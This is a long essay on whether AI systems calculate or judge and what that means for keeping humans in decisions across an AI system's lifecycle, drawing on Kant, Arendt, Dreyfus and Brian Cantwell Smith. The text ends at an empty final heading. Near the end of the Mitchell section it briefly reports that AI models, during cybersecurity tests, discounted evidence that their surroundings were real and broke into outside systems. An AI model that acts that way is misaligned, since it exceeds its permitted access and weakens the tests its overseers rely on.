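# Calculation, judgement and the case for human decisions across the AI lifecycle

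## What judgement, calculation and a human in the loop mean

Philosophers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can exercise judgement or can only calculate. Many people who think that machines cannot judge conclude that humans must keep making decisions at every stage of an AI system's life, from choosing its purpose to switching it off.

The contrast between judgement and calculation is older than machine learning. The political theorist Hannah Arendt drew it in the 1971 essay *Lying in Politics*, writing that the planners of the Vietnam War, who put percentages on the risks of the actions they were considering, "did not judge; they calculated". The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum applied it to computers in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Its best-known recent defender is the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. *Mathematical decisions and non-causal elements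 of explainable AI* (2019) explains that Smith calls the calculative rationality of present-day algorithms "reckoning".

### One patient, one score

A doctor on a hospital ward sees an alert for sepsis, a reaction to infection that kills many hospital patients and responds best to early treatment. The alert comes from the Epic Sepsis Model, a program sold by the hospital-software company Epic Systems. It scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using its second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed that version through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis. At those thresholds, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients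 it flagged had sepsis, depending on the site.

So the doctor knows that most patients with such an alert do not have sepsis, and that some do and may die of it. The score is not even a probability, as *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out; a higher number means a higher risk, and the alert is only a prompt to consider treatment. Perhaps this patient's fever comes from yesterday's operation. Perhaps the patient reacts badly to the usual antibiotic. A hospital protocol may narrow the options, but where it runs out the doctor has to exercise judgement, which in its minimal sense is deciding what a particular case calls for when no rule settles it. (Some authors pack more into the word, such as caring about the outcome or being answerable for it, and their arguments often depend on the addition.)

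Calculation is deriving outputs from inputs by a computable procedure, whether someone wrote the procedure by hand or a machine learned it from data. The first version of the sepsis model was a logistic regression, roughly a weighted sum of facts about the patient. The second combines many small decision trees and uses 66 features of the patient's record. Both versions calculate, and so does a doctor who adds up points on the organ failure scale used in the clinical definition of sepsis. The definitions of calculation and judgement don't mention people or machines, because defining judgement as something humans do would settle the dispute by stipulation.

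### Gates and switches

In treatment decisions, the doctor is a human in the loop, meaning that the system's output takes effect only after a person acts on it. Suppose instead that the hospital connected the model to its ordering system, so that the model ordered blood tests unless a nurse cancelled them. The nurse would be a human on the loop, someone who watches a system act on its own and can stop it.

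Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person in the loop a "gate" and the person on the loop a "switch". They distinguish the two by asking whether the process would still produce an output without the person's contribution. For a person in the loop, it would not. An older scale of automation treats the difference as one of degree, with a computer that acts if the human approves at level 5 and one that acts unless the human vetoes in time at level 6. For Baum and Laux, the person's causal role differs in kind between the two levels. By their test, someone whose signature is mandatory is in the loop however little thought they give it. Being "in the loop" is therefore a causal position that a person can hold without judging anything.

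Whether a human is in the loop also depends on the process in question. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model that estimates the risk of fraud when someone asks for an advance on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. High-risk requests go to an official, who sees no score and does not know that the model made the referral. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the system, describes the human decision as "the ultimate safeguard". According to the same record, some requests receive automatic approval. So an official is in the loop when a referral from the model ends in refusal, but some payments go out with no human in the loop.

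The meaning of "in the loop" varies, which causes much confusion. *Human Agency and Oversight*, using wording from the European Commission's 2019 expert group, defines it as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and defines "on the loop" as the capability for intervention during design, together with monitoring. The nurse who could cancel each blood test but need not do so is in the loop by that definition but on the loop by Baum and Laux's, which is more useful for asking who actually decides.

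### Decisions before and after the bedside

Other people have already made many decisions by the time an alert reaches the ward. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an intergovernmental standard that ministers last revised in 2024, lists seven phases in the lifecycle of an AI system: planning and design, collecting and processing data, building or adapting a model, testing, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. The phases often repeat and need not come in order. Separating the use of a system in single cases from the monitoring of its performance over many cases makes eight stages, and the sepsis model provides an example of a decision at each.

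| Stage | A decision at that stage |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether to predict sepsis at all, and what an alert should prompt staff to do |
| Data and labels | What counts as a case of sepsis, and which facts about a patient the model may use |
| Training | Whether to retune the model on the hospital's own past patients |
| Testing | How many missed cases to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms |
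| Deployment | At what score the alert appears |
| Use in single cases | Whether to treat this patient now |
| Monitoring | How large a fall in accuracy, or a gap between groups of patients, calls for retraining |
| Retirement | When to withdraw the first version, which more than 100 organisations still ran in August 2025 |

These early decisions have large effects. Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in one health system and at 37 in another to catch 60 per cent of cases in each. The first version of the model took antibiotic orders as an input, which they suggest may have contributed to its poor performance. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model was partly predicting what the staff knew.

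Other sources divide the lifecycle differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list for medical AI ends with an evaluation of real-world performance and has no retirement phase. *Failures in the Loop* (2024), an editorial in an engineering journal, uses four phases, from "initiate" to "manage and operate". People who write rules for AI tend to look at the late stages. Researchers at MIT used a language model to analyse a collection of AI governance documents and found that they mention risks most often in connection with deployment and operation, and less often with gathering data.

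### The argument in five steps

People seldom write out the whole route from "AI only calculates" to "a human must decide at every stage". It needs at least these steps:

1. AI systems only calculate.
2. What only calculates cannot judge.
3. Some decisions at every stage of the lifecycle need judgement.
4. A person must supply that judgement at that stage, and nobody can supply it earlier.
5. A person placed at that stage will in fact supply it.

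Steps 1 and 2 concern whether AI systems can judge, and steps 3 to 5 concern where a human decision is needed if they cannot. Someone can accept the first two steps and still reject the conclusion, as many writers do.

In the sense of "calculate" given above, the claim that AI systems calculate is hard to dispute. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give the standard reason. Today's models, and the programs that monitor them, run on digital computers, so a Turing machine (Alan Turing's idealised rule-following device) could compute anything that they compute. Training changes which function a machine computes, but it remains a computing machine. It is harder to show that AI systems only calculate. Describing a doctor's diagnosis as a pattern of firing neurons does not show that the doctor made no diagnosis, and a critic may say the same about describing a model as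 arithmetic. Step 1 does not explain why no computable procedure could amount to judging, so anyone who holds step 2 owes that explanation.

Step 3 requires only that some decisions at each stage call for judgement. *Failures in the Loop* gives a reason to think that they do: at each point where people decide how to build or apply an AI system, they have to weigh the values of several groups, and many of those values conflict or have no common measure. But sometimes a system cannot settle a question only because it lacks a fact. Li and colleagues give the example of a reference in a bibliography. A checker who reads only the paper cannot tell whether the cited work exists, because a real entry and an invented one look the same on the page. A program that searches the literature can find this out.

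Step 4 contains two claims, that the judgement must come from a person and that it must come at that stage. Li and colleagues accept a version of the first, holding that people or institutions must authorise a system's goals and any change to them. They reject the second, arguing that people can exercise judgement when they design the system rather than while it runs, or through an institution's procedures rather than through an operator. The hospital that fixes an alert threshold does something similar when it weighs missed cases against false alarms once for thousands of patients.

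Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, extend the idea to AI agents, systems that plan and act over many steps. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved each reply, she would lose the benefit of having the agent, so she sets out rules and values in advance and specifies when the agent must turn to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the instructions. The obvious worry is that her decisions are too far removed from what the agent does. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers agents that would combine battlefield data for target selection, and grants that humans need not decide every step. But such an agent breaks a commander's order into sub-goals and reorders them as circumstances change, and at some point, Davidovic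 argues, nobody's intention explains why a particular target was hit. Davidovic leaves open where that point lies, and the answer probably depends on whether people wanted human judgement for safety, to have someone responsible, out of respect for human dignity, or to keep institutions stable.

Without step 5 the conclusion would have little point, since a person who adds no judgement only fills a position. The sepsis model shows how this could happen. If one counts every score above the threshold separately, staff at the four health systems would have had to investigate between 24 and 69 of them to find one that came within four hours of sepsis. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats judgement as a resource that people deplete under load and have to replenish, so a nap is sometimes the sound operational decision. People who check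 AI output can miss errors, and Li and colleagues note that they also sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Three strengths of the claim that AI lacks judgement

The boldest version is that judgement is impossible in principle for anything that works by calculation, whatever its size or training. An article from London Business School comes close to this when it says that a machine "does not exercise judgement", whatever it does through AI. The in-principle claim depends on all of step 2, and no improvement in performance can be evidence against it.

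A more cautious version of the claim is that AI systems as now built lack judgement. *Failures in the Loop* calls choices between conflicting values "currently impossible for AI" and says that AI cannot "yet" act in a morally responsible way. Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* says that machine learning is strong at matching patterns, but that in many cases people have labelled the data beforehand. Such claims need to be dated and rechecked. In December 2026 the strongest AI systems prove theorems that had been open for decades and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Li and colleagues report that AI generates 75 per cent of new code at Google, and that engineers then approve it.

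In the weakest version, AI systems do judge, but unreliably. The question is then how often they judge correctly. Li and colleagues offer a simple way to think about this, though they write about correct work in general, not judgement. Let *p* be the lowest chance that a system gets one unit of work right, given that all the units before it were right. The chance that *n* units in a row are all correct is then at least *p* to the power *n*. If *p* is 95 per cent, this lower bound stays above one half for 13 units; if *p* is 99 per cent, it does so for 68. Human checks can therefore be further apart as the system improves, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent requirement for a human decision at every stage.

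Which version someone holds also affects what could change their mind. Philosophical argument and the theory of computation bear on steps 1 and 2, and nothing else bears on the in-principle claim. Tests of AI systems on cases that no rule settles bear on the two weaker claims, but a high score will not persuade someone who thinks that the machine reached it by calculating and therefore did not judge. The useful evidence on steps 3 and 4 is mostly in field records, which can show at which stage a decision went wrong and whether anyone could have made it well beforehand. Experiments on people who supervise AI bear on step 5. A statute can require a person to decide even if a machine would decide better, but legal texts cannot show that a machine lacks judgement.

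## Brian Cantwell Smith's argument that AI reckons but does not judge

Brian Cantwell Smith (1950–2025), who trained as a computer scientist and later became a philosopher at the University of Toronto, explains what calculation leaves out of judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019). He argues that the world does not come already divided into objects with properties, so part of intelligence is dividing it up sensibly. To do this well, a thinker must know that its ideas are about something beyond them, give them up when the world proves them wrong, and care whether they are right. Smith grants that AI systems have become better at dividing up the world, but he sees no progress on the other requirements and concludes that these systems only reckon.

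The word "reckoning" comes from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in the seventeenth century that reason is "nothing but reckoning". Smith uses it to mean manipulating representations without understanding what they are about or being able to hold them to account. He did not use the word contemptuously, and he expected reckoning machines to change the world.

### Islands on a map

Smith divides the history of AI into two waves and examines what each assumed about the world. In the first, which the philosopher John Haugeland named "Good Old-Fashioned AI", programmers wrote down facts and rules as symbols and the machine drew inferences from them. Given that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, for example, it could infer that Socrates is mortal. This works if the world consists of separate, well-defined things with unambiguous relations between them, but most of the world isn't like that.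 Hauser, reviewing *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls the kind of program that might recommend boiling water for an infected kidney. Boiling would end the infection, but such a program can't connect the treatment with the patient's death until somebody adds another rule, and there are always more rules to add.

A reviewer who works on medical computing gives a less dramatic example in the London Review of Books' *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate*. One standard terminology for patient records files arteries under soft tissue, which is reasonable if soft tissue means anything that isn't bone. But the terminology then classes an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, as a disorder of soft tissue, and no doctor talks that way. The same review describes Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense in a form computers could use. More than a thousand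 person-years of work produced over 24 million facts, but not the advance in machine understanding its builders had hoped for.

First-wave AI programs took many steps of inference over a few closely related variables. In machine learning, the second wave, a neural network takes few steps over an enormous number of variables, such as the pixels of a photograph, each only weakly related to the answer. To explain why this works better, Smith likens the first wave's starting point to a map of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario, and a neural network's to an aerial photograph that also shows the rock under the water. The map outlines every island, so anyone can count them. In the photograph the rock rises and sinks gradually, so the number of islands depends on how much detail one includes. Smith thinks this difficulty arises because the bay has more in it than the word "island" can convey, not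 because the question is vague, as philosophers would usually say.

The step from photograph to map is an example of what Smith calls registration, which means making sense of the world as made up of particular objects, properties and relations. People register the world partly according to their interests and projects, so a canoeist and a tax assessor might count the islands differently, and both might be right. Smith considers registration the most important task of intelligence. The makers of first-wave AI registered the world themselves, without noticing, and gave the machine the result. The sepsis model also depends on a registration, because somebody had to decide where sepsis begins in a range of sick patients.

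Smith credits machine learning with registering some things without such help, for instance in game-playing. But he thinks people lose much of this gain when they reduce a network's rich internal state to a single tag or a credit score. He doubts that "explainable AI", the effort to make systems give reasons for their outputs, will help as much as its supporters hope, because the explanations have to use the same coarse concepts that lost the detail.

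### The swapped USB stick

Smith argues that when a computer follows an instruction to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, it is not dealing with that particular stick. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes the passage at length. Suppose a trickster swaps the stick for another just before the copying starts. The computer copies the file onto the trickster's stick.

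A person at the desk could also have missed the swap, so the mistake alone proves little. The user meant one particular object, but the computer has only a description, "what is in the drive", which fitted the user's stick before the swap and fits the trickster's stick afterwards. The computer has done exactly what the description required, yet the file is not on the stick the user meant. Smith claims that the computer has no way to represent these as two different situations, whereas a person who learns of the swap sees at once what went wrong.

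Having the computer check the USB stick's serial number would defeat most tricksters, but it only adds a detail to the description the stick must match. A good enough forgery would match the longer description too, and the user would still have meant the original. Smith points out that, at the moment of copying, the right stick and the wrong one need not differ physically in any way the computer can detect. One of them is right because of facts about the past and other places: whose stick it is, where it has been and what the user wanted it for. On his account, representation exists so that a system can behave appropriately towards things it is not in direct causal contact with, and people manage this with the help of a vast network of social practices. Keer, using a phrase from Smith's earlier book *On the Origin of Objects*, says that representation happens in the "middle distance", neither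 tied to whatever is in front of the system nor cut off from it.

Smith aimed the example at researchers who, between the two waves of AI, argued that intelligence needs a body embedded in an environment. He thought they had a point, but the computer and the stick are already connected to their surroundings.

The case shows that this command, on this computer, does not pick out an object, but not that no program could keep track of one. A program could log where a stick came from and ask the user whenever there was a gap in the record, which is roughly how an archivist looks after a manuscript. Smith would presumably reply that the archivist knows there is a particular manuscript to be right or wrong about, while the program merely has more records. Whether he is entitled to that reply depends on the other half of his argument.

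### Deferring to the world, and giving a damn

In an article for Scientific American, Smith imagines that his cup of coffee seems to jump two inches into the air by itself. He would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that somebody had jostled the desk, or that an earthquake had started. Impossible things don't happen, so when one appears to, he assumes he has made a mistake and looks for the error. If he finds none, he may have to conclude that the concepts he was using were wrong.

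Smith calls this attitude deferring. When a representation and the world conflict, the world has authority, and that holds for whole schemes of registration as well as for single perceptions. Giving a machine a very good model of the world would therefore not be enough, because no model is complete, and someone with judgement is always prepared to find that the model in use does not fit. Smith illustrates this with childcare. Parents leave an adult in charge because a child, after a catastrophe, may protest that he or she did everything the parents said.

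Smith argues that a system that defers must also care. He took this idea from Haugeland, who said that computers "don't give a damn". Epoché Magazine (2023) uses the line to argue that nobody should trust software with decisions about life and death. For Smith, caring means that the system is vulnerable to real threats, that the difference between right and wrong matters to it, and that it takes itself to be a knower who can get things wrong. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, Schrier distinguishes three things: labelling some pixels as a cat, refusing to apply the label because the animal would then become dinner, and refusing while minding that the host will be upset. On Schrier's reading, living creatures have a stake in their picture of the world because a false picture can kill them, and the main thing AI lacks may be a body that suffers the consequences,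 rather than a better brain.

Deferring to the world may not require caring. A program that compares its forecasts with measurements and discards those that fail defers to the world in practice, whether or not anything matters to it. A defender of Smith could answer that nobody can list in advance everything worth checking, and that someone who cares about the outcome will keep looking after checking everything on the list. That is plausible of people, but whether something other than caring could keep a system looking is an empirical question, and Smith offers an argument about what understanding is rather than evidence.

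Smith defines judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought", grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and appropriate to the situation. "Dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded, since he also asks for commitment. He likens judgement to *phronesis*, the ancient Greek term for practical wisdom, and says that people find it lacking in someone who fails to consider the consequences. Keer admits to feeling unsteady at this point, and the complaint is fair. The USB stick example concerns a fairly specific capacity, the ability to mean one particular object. Wisdom and virtue go well beyond both that ability and judgement in the minimal sense. An AI system could conceivably exercise minimal judgement well without having any commitments, and Smith's book gives no reason to find that surprising.

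### What Smith claimed about machines, and what he feared

Smith did not reserve judgement for humans. Schrier reports that he was sympathetic to materialist theories of mind and said several times that nothing in his arguments excludes a genuinely intelligent AI. In the abstract of *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on his book *The promise of artificial intelligence*, Smith limits his claim to "AI as currently conceived". He argues that more data and computing power will not turn reckoning into judgement, because present approaches do not attempt what is missing. Wilson (2019), reviewing the book, quotes him as seeing nothing on the horizon, even in imagination, that would lead to machines with full-scale judgement.

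Smith was terrified that people would rely on reckoning systems where a situation demands judgement. He was also terrified that people would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect less than judgement from one another. He told Brocklehurst, in *Brian Cantwell Smith on what alarms him*, that this might happen if we redefined teaching and advising as whatever a machine can do, instead of asking whether the machine can teach children or advise patients well enough.

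Smith argues that until AI is genuinely intelligent, people should use it only if they will take responsibility for how it registers the world, for each inference it draws and for all of its data. This does not require a person at every stage, since someone can be responsible for a step they did not carry out. Taken literally, the condition would rule out most machine learning, because nobody can inspect and vouch for each of the billions of small inferential steps in a large network. Hauser reads Smith's main recommendation less strictly, as always bringing human judgement into the use of these systems, and notes Smith's interest in putting "algorithms in the loop" to support human judgement.

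In the interview, Smith takes an even softer position. He wants to ask what skills a task requires and then find the combination of people and machines that supplies them, and he rejects treating the two as rivals. Smith would have a machine calculate pi to a million decimals and a person teach ethics to schoolchildren. A machine may soon do the first classification of an X-ray, he suggests, while an experienced doctor works out what the finding means for the patient's life. He adds that people currently do many things badly, such as driving.

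### Pamuk's objections

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk grants that Smith may have described genuine intelligence well, but doubts that his description tells anyone when to use AI. People often fall short of that description themselves. Smith admits this and calls judgement an ideal; when people deplore the state of public debate, he takes their complaints as a sign that they still remember the norms. Pamuk is hardly reassured. Humans' capacity for judgement is by itself a poor reason to always keep a human in charge. It would help to know how often people judge well, what happens when they don't, and whether AI does worse at the same decisions. Some decisions that appear to require judgement might even go better without a human in the loop.

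Human failures to judge do not affect Smith's claim about machines, since they cannot show that an AI system judges. They do weaken the argument from that claim to a policy, because Smith needs the person in the loop to supply judgement, and his standard for judgement is so high that the person often will not meet it.

Pamuk also notices that people tend to narrow their definitions of intelligence as machines improve. In the eighteenth century, people saw feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, and the Marquis de Condorcet thought calculation was the foundation of all intellectual operations. Once machines could calculate, it became common to call calculation mindless. Smith does not defend his definition against rivals, so a sceptic may suspect that he chose it to require slightly more than computers could do in 2019. I think this suspicion goes too far, because practical wisdom is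 a much older ideal than the computer, but it is a good reason to ask for tests that stay the same as machines improve.

Smith fears that people will hand judgement tasks to reckoning machines, but he gives no criterion for telling the two kinds of task apart. Pamuk suspects that many tasks start to look like reckoning only after a machine does them well. Smith held, for example, that controlling a car safely in a city would take judgement, while the London Review of Books' reviewer thought that careful engineering might make a car safe enough "even if it doesn't really know what it is doing". If such a car turns out to be safe, Smith's followers can say that city driving never needed judgement, but they would then be sorting tasks by what machines can do, which he warned against. Pamuk finds a possible criterion in the work of the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, namely that political decisions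 need judgement and purely technical ones do not. But Coeckelbergh thinks that almost every issue about AI is political, so the criterion would leave very little to reckoning.

Some moral theories do not need the distinction between reckoning and judgement. For a utilitarian, acting rightly means solving a maximisation problem, and a machine with good data may solve it better than a person whose place in the world is a source of bias. Hobbes, who thought that reason is reckoning, would not separate the two either. Smith can partly answer the utilitarian, because somebody has to decide what data to collect, what counts as a benefit and who counts as a person affected, and these decisions are a form of registration. This answer does not support his claim about caring, because a utilitarian can agree that registration is difficult and still deny that whoever does it must have something at stake.

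### Whether language models refer to the world

Smith wrote before the rise of large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. If the words LLMs produce are not about anything, his case is easy to make, because a system can hardly hold its representations accountable to the world if they are not about the world.

The worry predates LLMs. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every word leads only to more words. LLMs turn fragments of text into vectors, or long lists of numbers, and compute with those. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a vector could be about a dog, and not merely related to other vectors. They discuss a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which an octopus taps the telegraph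 cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. Intuitively, the octopus means nothing by "coconut". Bender and Koller expected it to give itself away when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. LLMs now often answer that sort of question plausibly, so the prediction no longer supports the intuition.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the intuition is wrong about LLMs. Drawing on theories of how brain states represent things, they set two conditions for representation. First, the state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. The second condition makes error possible. A neuron selected to detect edges misrepresents the scene if it fires when no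 edge is there, whereas smoke was not selected to indicate fire and so cannot misrepresent it.

LLMs meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the text, much as most of us know about quarks only from what others have told us. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot more helpful and accurate. If training preserves an internal state because it helps to produce true answers, that state's success depends on how things are. They argue more cautiously that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game have developed internal states that track the board position and affect the moves they produce. In another experiment, GPT-3 did well when researchers showed it the numerical codes for some colours and asked for the codes of others.

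On this account, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained on lifelong recordings of what millions of people saw, heard and did. The model would still only predict the next clip, and it would need the right history of selection, just as a text model does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave open whether LLMs understand anything, and do not claim that the models have any conception of truth or falsity. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reasonably asks why reference matters if it is not evidence of understanding. It matters to Smith's argument because, if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, human readers do not simply project content onto an LLM's states, and those states can be wrong by a standard that does not depend on any reader's interpretation. But Smith also requires the system to recognise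 the error as an error and to care about it, and neither of their conditions provides that.

Other philosophers explain reference through the linguistic community. As Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that people have used the words in the training text to refer to things, and that a model can inherit that reference. People constantly inherit reference in this way. Someone who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because the name leads back to him through other speakers. This bears directly on the USB stick example, because if a chain of use can fix which individual a name picks out, then a speaker can mean a particular thing without being able to tell it from an impostor, and perhaps a machine can too. Rhee accepts that a model can inherit reference but wants an account of how the model uses it, and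 settles for a derivative kind of reference that rests on human practice and falls short of understanding.

The dispute continues. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have meaning only through a speaker's intentions, which may be implicit and impossible to articulate, and that LLMs have no such intentions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding matters but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. A reader who commented on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post for the Brains Blog compared LLMs with the simple controllers that regulate industrial machinery. Engineers also select those controllers' internal states because they guide successful behaviour, so either the controllers refer to the world too or the conditions are incomplete.

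The same post also suggests that if LLMs represent the world, they may divide it up differently from people, because their training rewards different things. In Smith's terms, that would be a kind of registration, though different from ours.

### Mitchell's restatement, and what has changed since 2019

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a friend of Smith's for thirty years, restated his case at a symposium in his memory. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Mitchell (2026) quotes his remark that no approach to AI has begun to address what constructing judgement would involve, and says that it "remains true today". She thinks LLMs support his complaint about registration, because they receive the world "on a silver platter" as text that humans wrote. In her view, they can talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake. *Brian Cantwell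 Smith, a philosopher at heart* (University of Toronto, 2026) reports that the consciousness researcher Güven Güzeldere said at the same event that LLMs confirm Smith's critique and do not overcome it.

Mitchell borrows an image from a children's book in which Grover, the *Sesame Street* monster, tours a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. At the end he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Mitchell says there is always an "Everything Else" outside an AI system's training data, however much it trains on, and that AI cannot yet deal with it reliably.

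AI has become much better at reckoning. Mitchell lists gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex code, protein structures and fluent conversation, and the recent proofs of long-open theorems belong on the list too. These achievements do not refute Smith, who predicted formidable reckoning. But they make his position harder to test, because he never said which achievement would count as more than reckoning.

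Some claims about AI's behaviour now look wrong. Schrier wrote in 2021 that no existing algorithm could even in principle balk at an impossible input or express moral outrage. Chatbots now routinely reject false premises and decline requests on moral grounds. One can reply that they only produce the words, but that is no longer an objection about something they fail to do. Mitchell's statement that AI lacks a world model also seems too broad, because the board-game and colour experiments found at least parts of one.

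The silver platter describes a model trained on text alone better than it describes some newer systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with the robot's own movements, so that some internal states survive because they help the robot act successfully. Software agents run code and try something else when it fails. They defer to the world in a modest, practical sense, but not reliably. For example, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real when they broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

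A comment under Mitchell's essay also supports Smith's first fear. A lawyer who teaches a course on AI and litigation in New York wrote that firms already use reckoning tools for problems that demand judgement, and gave the example of invented case references that attorneys do not bother to check. The example is odd because looking up whether a case exists takes no judgement, and a program could do it. It was the attorneys who failed to exercise judgement, when they filed what they had not read.

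## Arguments that no set of rules can replace judgement

Smith's case against machine judgement depends on how a thinker relates to the world, whereas an older family of arguments starts from rules. According to these arguments, rules don't cover every case, or don't settle how to apply them, so judging must involve something besides following rules. A computer only follows rules and therefore cannot judge. If this is right, it gives a reason why something that only calculates could not judge, which step 2 of the five-step argument lacks. But most of these arguments predate modern machine learning, and the people who made them were usually thinking of rules that somebody writes down.

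### A rule for applying rules

The basic argument comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), which defines judgement as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. Suppose a hospital protocol requires antibiotics for any patient with a suspected infection and a failing organ. The doctor still has to decide whether this patient's confusion is a sign of organ failure or of poor sleep. The hospital could add a rule about confusion, but the doctor would then have to decide whether that rule fits the patient, and a third rule would raise the same problem. Allison's *Kant's Theory of Taste* (2001) explains that rules for applying rules lead to an infinite regress, so at some point a person must simply see that the case falls under the rule.

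Kant considered judgement a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. He wrote that a doctor, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules and still blunder, either from a lack of natural judgement or from too little practice on examples and real cases. He made an exception for the most general concepts, such as cause, because he thought philosophy could specify in advance what they apply to.

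In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant distinguished two kinds of judgement. Determining judgement starts from a known rule or concept and places a particular case under it, as when a football referee decides whether a ball that struck a defender's arm was a handball. Reflecting judgement starts from the particular case and has to find a general idea that covers it. Doctors need it when several patients arrive with the same symptoms, which match no disease they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that Kant used reflecting judgement to account for sorting nature into species, finding a flower beautiful, and even forming all concepts that come from experience. Allison argues that ordinary judgements about the world involve both kinds, so a referee who seems only to apply the rule book uses some reflecting judgement too.

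The regress is a good argument against the idea that judging consists entirely of consulting rules, but it is much weaker against machines, because they don't work entirely by consulting rules either. A processor that executes an instruction to add two numbers does not look up another instruction on how to carry out the first. The arrangement of its circuits makes the addition happen, and this ends the regress, as a practised talent does for a person.

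A follower of Kant could answer that circuits only handle inputs in a standard form, and that the judging happened when somebody put them into that form. This is a fair description of a program that receives "confusion: yes" from a nurse. It is less accurate for a neural network that takes in a photograph of a mole and outputs a probability of skin cancer, since nobody wrote a rule for what skin cancer looks like. Developers train such a network on examples, and Kant thought that people sharpen their judgement on examples too. The resemblance does not prove that the network judges, but the regress argument gives no reason to say that only the dermatologist does.

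Reflecting judgement looks harder for a machine because nobody supplies the concept. Some programs sort unlabelled data into groups, but people usually choose how many groups to look for and decide afterwards which ones are meaningful. Kant's main example, judging a flower beautiful, also involves more than sorting, since he held that the person judging expects everyone else to agree.

### What the Vietnam planners left out

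Arendt based her account of political judgement on Kant's idea of reflecting judgement. After the leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret official study of how the United States had conducted the Vietnam War, she charged that the war's planners had calculated instead of judging. She wrote that they prided themselves on being rational, looked for formulas that would bring very different events under one law, and treated political facts as if they were as necessary as events in physics. Their memos sometimes gave her the impression that a computer had been let loose in Southeast Asia.

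Arendt objected that human affairs are contingent. Things could always have gone otherwise, and no law fixes what people will do next. Life insurers can use probability very successfully without knowing which of their customers will die this year, because they have a settled list of outcomes and a long record of similar cases. But Arendt thought that politics has at most precedents and no general rules, because every person can begin something nobody foresaw. An official who gives one outcome a probability of 30 per cent and another 70 has already decided which outcomes to consider, and the percentages can't show that the list is complete. Arendt wanted people to look at the matter from the standpoints of others when there is no rule to apply. She added that the resulting judgement is valid only for those whose standpoints they have considered.

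This argument is convincing about the planners, but they were human. Their example shows that people can calculate where they ought to judge, which weakens step 5, the assumption that a person placed at a decision will supply judgement. It leaves open whether a machine could judge. Contingency is a problem for any decision-maker with a fixed list of outcomes, and a system that could extend its list when something new happened would avoid this problem about as well as a person does.

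### Know-how that nobody wrote down

In the 1960s, and again in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption that a computer could reproduce any orderly human behaviour by following formal rules. He argued that people rely on skills and familiarity that they have never put into words. Someone crossing a crowded room notices the chairs and elbows, and not the colour of the ceiling, without first working out which facts matter. A program that works from written facts needs a rule for which facts are relevant, then another for when that rule is relevant, and so on, which is the regress Kant described.

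Dreyfus also argued that a rule can describe a skill without being one the skilled person follows. A physicist can write down an equation for how a cyclist stays upright, but the cyclist doesn't solve it.

The history of AI built on hand-written rules, including Cyc, largely supports Dreyfus. Neural networks changed the argument. In the introduction to the 1992 edition, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus accepted that a network can learn from examples without anyone stating a rule, and asked how it would generalise. Any finite set of examples fits many different patterns, and he doubted that a network would pick the ones people find natural unless it had human needs and something like a human body.

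Unlike the objection about rules, this one can be tested. Language models have no bodies, yet they have learned much of the human sense of what is relevant from text alone. Dreyfus's point about background know-how still explains why programmers could not write that sense down, but it no longer explains why a computer could not have it.

### Uncodifiability

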